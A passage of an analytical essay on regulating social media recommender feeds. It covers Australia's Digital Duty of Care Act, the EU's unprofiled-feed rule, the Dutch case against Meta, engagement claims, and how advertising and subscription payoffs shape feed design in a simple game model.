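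Governments can change the options directly. Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, as Smalley reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). As set out in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose whether to keep personal recommendations by default or see only the friends and creators they follow.

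Users don't have this choice yet. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the Act lets the communications minister make the detailed rules, on which the government is still consulting, and that the wider duty of care has a 12-month transition. The announced choice determines whose posts appear but lets the platform decide their order, so the followed-accounts feed needn't be chronological.

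*Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Act passed the Senate after the government agreed with the Greens to let users sue companies for damages. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, which is large compared with the cost of obeying. If Australia provides 2% of a company's revenue, and a followed-accounts feed halves the revenue from each user who chooses it, the company would lose 1% of its turnover even if every Australian user chose it. Obeying would then be cheaper if the chance of a maximum fine for disobeying was above 20%. If only a tenth of Australian users chose the feed, a chance above 2% would be enough.

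How many users opt out will depend on the design. Most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, in which people get recommendations only if they ask for them, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. An Irish bill would do this by barring video platforms from using recommendations based on profiling for adults who hadn't opted in, according to People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The US government objected to Australia's plans in September, and Smalley quotes its concern about "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The Act may otherwise have only a modest effect on adults' feeds. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted in an analysis of the September draft that recommender systems were not on the list of features the duty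 treats as harmful to adults.

In a related rule, the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option "not based on profiling", as Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital Duty of Care* points out. Such a feed can still recommend strangers' posts. TikTok said in 2023 that its European version would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. Australia's option would show Ana the cycling club's posts, while TikTok's would show her whatever was popular in her city, including posts she would never have picked.

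An option has little effect if the app keeps switching it off. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, arguing that Facebook and Instagram made the unprofiled feed hard to find and returned people to the recommended one when they reopened the app. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users easy access to the option and preserve their choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. The feed game would predict Meta's design choices, since a platform that must offer a less profitable feed gains by making it inconvenient.

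### What an opt-out does to the other feeds

A right to opt out of recommendations could also change the ranked feed for people who keep using it. A user can opt out without losing her connections to friends, as she would if she left the platform, so the company can no longer rely on that loss to keep her in a feed she dislikes.

Suppose Ana's followed-accounts feed is worth 4.5 to her. She would abandon a Provocative feed, which gives her 4, but keep an Agreeable one, which gives her 5. If enough users are like her, the company would earn more by dropping the insults, because it earns 6 from a user who accepts the Agreeable feed and much less from one who opts out. But she would also abandon a Mixed feed, which gives her only 3 until she starts to seek other views. The company would lose her while it waited months for her habits to change.

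On these numbers, the law shifts the payoffs towards comfort. It protects users from feeds they dislike, which is a good reason to have it, but companies then take a greater risk when they show users anything that takes time to appreciate. Ana's own list of accounts may also be one-sided, particularly if the algorithm helped build it, as Gauthier and colleagues' results from X suggest.

Unlike voluntary change, a law binds competing platforms on the same date, so a company has much less reason to fear that giving up engagement will lose viewing time to its rivals. Governments could use laws to coordinate a move to more varied feeds, but neither Australia nor the EU requires platforms to show people opposing views. Few democracies would want officials to decide which views count as opposing.

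### Half the engagement

Two days after Australia published its draft, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told journalists there that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch to a chronological feed, and that their satisfaction drops sharply. He said such feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that legislators regard time on the platform as the harm, so they want the drop in engagement that Mosseri warned about. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, similarly suggests that a change that reduces platforms' revenue might benefit the people who scroll less.

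Lower engagement doesn't by itself show that a feed has become better for its users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed that stopped hooking Ana's impulsive self could cut her visit from 19 items to 10 while raising its value to her from 1 to 10. But if the new feed chose worse posts, so that she lost interest after 10 items instead of 20, engagement would also drop by about half, and the value of the visit would fall from 20 to 10.

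Satisfaction is better evidence, and Constantin passes over it too quickly in claiming that Mosseri wasn't arguing that users would be worse off. If people like the chronological feed less after trying it, they are worse off. This objection is strongest against a law that forces the feed on everyone. Under Australia's plan, disappointed users can go back to recommendations, and those who stay with the chronological feed presumably prefer it. Average satisfaction among users whom a company had assigned to the feed would be weak evidence about those who chose it.

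The figure is an upper limit. In Facebook's 2020 experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% over three months, and in Gauthier and colleagues' study, users who switched off X's algorithm showed no significant change in engagement. Constantin adds that brands post so often partly because the ranked feed rewarded it. If so, a chronological feed might become more pleasant once enough people used it and brands adjusted, but it might also get worse, since posting more often is the easiest way to be seen in it.

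Mosseri's statement is most convincing as a description of Instagram's payoffs. A company that expects to lose up to half of a user's engagement won't voluntarily make a chronological feed the default. This supports the case for a law if the feed is worth having, and explains why the law needs penalties. The statement doesn't show what would happen if Instagram ranked posts for something other than engagement.

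### Advertising and subscriptions

Charging users would change platforms' payoffs without any rule about how they rank items. Banchio and colleagues note that advertising supplied almost 97% of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. If ads earn one cent an item, the feed where Ana views 19 items earns 19 cents a visit, and the one where she stops after 10 earns 10 cents. With subscriptions, the second feed would earn more, because Ana would pay up to ten times as much for it if she could tell them apart.

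Suppose a subscription platform's payoff simply equals the user's, because it can charge more for a feed that people value more.

| | Users accept | Users seek other views |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeable feed** | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Provocative feed** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Mixed feed** | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |

With subscriptions, the Provocative feed earns less than the Agreeable one whatever users do, so the platform has no reason to add insults. But the comfortable outcome is an equilibrium again, because a platform that switched to a Mixed feed while users stayed put would see its payoff fall from 5 to 3. In the altered feed game, the platform gained by returning to an Agreeable feed while users were still seeking other views. Subscriptions remove that incentive, since the platform would get 4 by returning and 7 by keeping the Mixed feed. A joint move by the platform and its users could therefore last,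 though somebody would still have to arrange it.

The length of the subscription also matters. If users take 26 weeks to start exploring a Mixed feed, they get 3 a week for the first half of the year and 7 for the second. That averages 5, the same as the Agreeable feed. A subscriber who paid for the year in advance would decide whether to renew when the feed was at its best, while one who paid by the month would probably have cancelled long before then.

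Subscribers don't necessarily benefit from everything they value. Banchio and colleagues point out in the 2025 version that when a platform serves only careful users and they have no good alternative, it can take the whole benefit from them through its price, just as it could through advertisements.

The evidence that paying customers get different content comes mainly from news. Yan and Miller found that polarising articles reduced a newspaper's subscriptions, which suggests that paying readers would get less provocative content, but not that they would get less content they agree with. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers charge for every copy and still slant the news. However, Chopra and colleagues' results suggest that a publisher could offer balanced news without losing many customers.

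People who pay for social media usually pay to remove advertisements. Meta's ad-free subscription in Europe and YouTube Premium both leave the recommendations in place, and a company that earns most of its money from advertising has little reason to build a second ranking system for the minority who pay. Researchers could test the effect of payment by comparing the same people's feeds before and after they subscribe, on a platform that earns most of its money from subscriptions. Comparing subscribers' feeds with everyone else's wouldn't isolate that effect, because subscribers are probably keener users to begin with.
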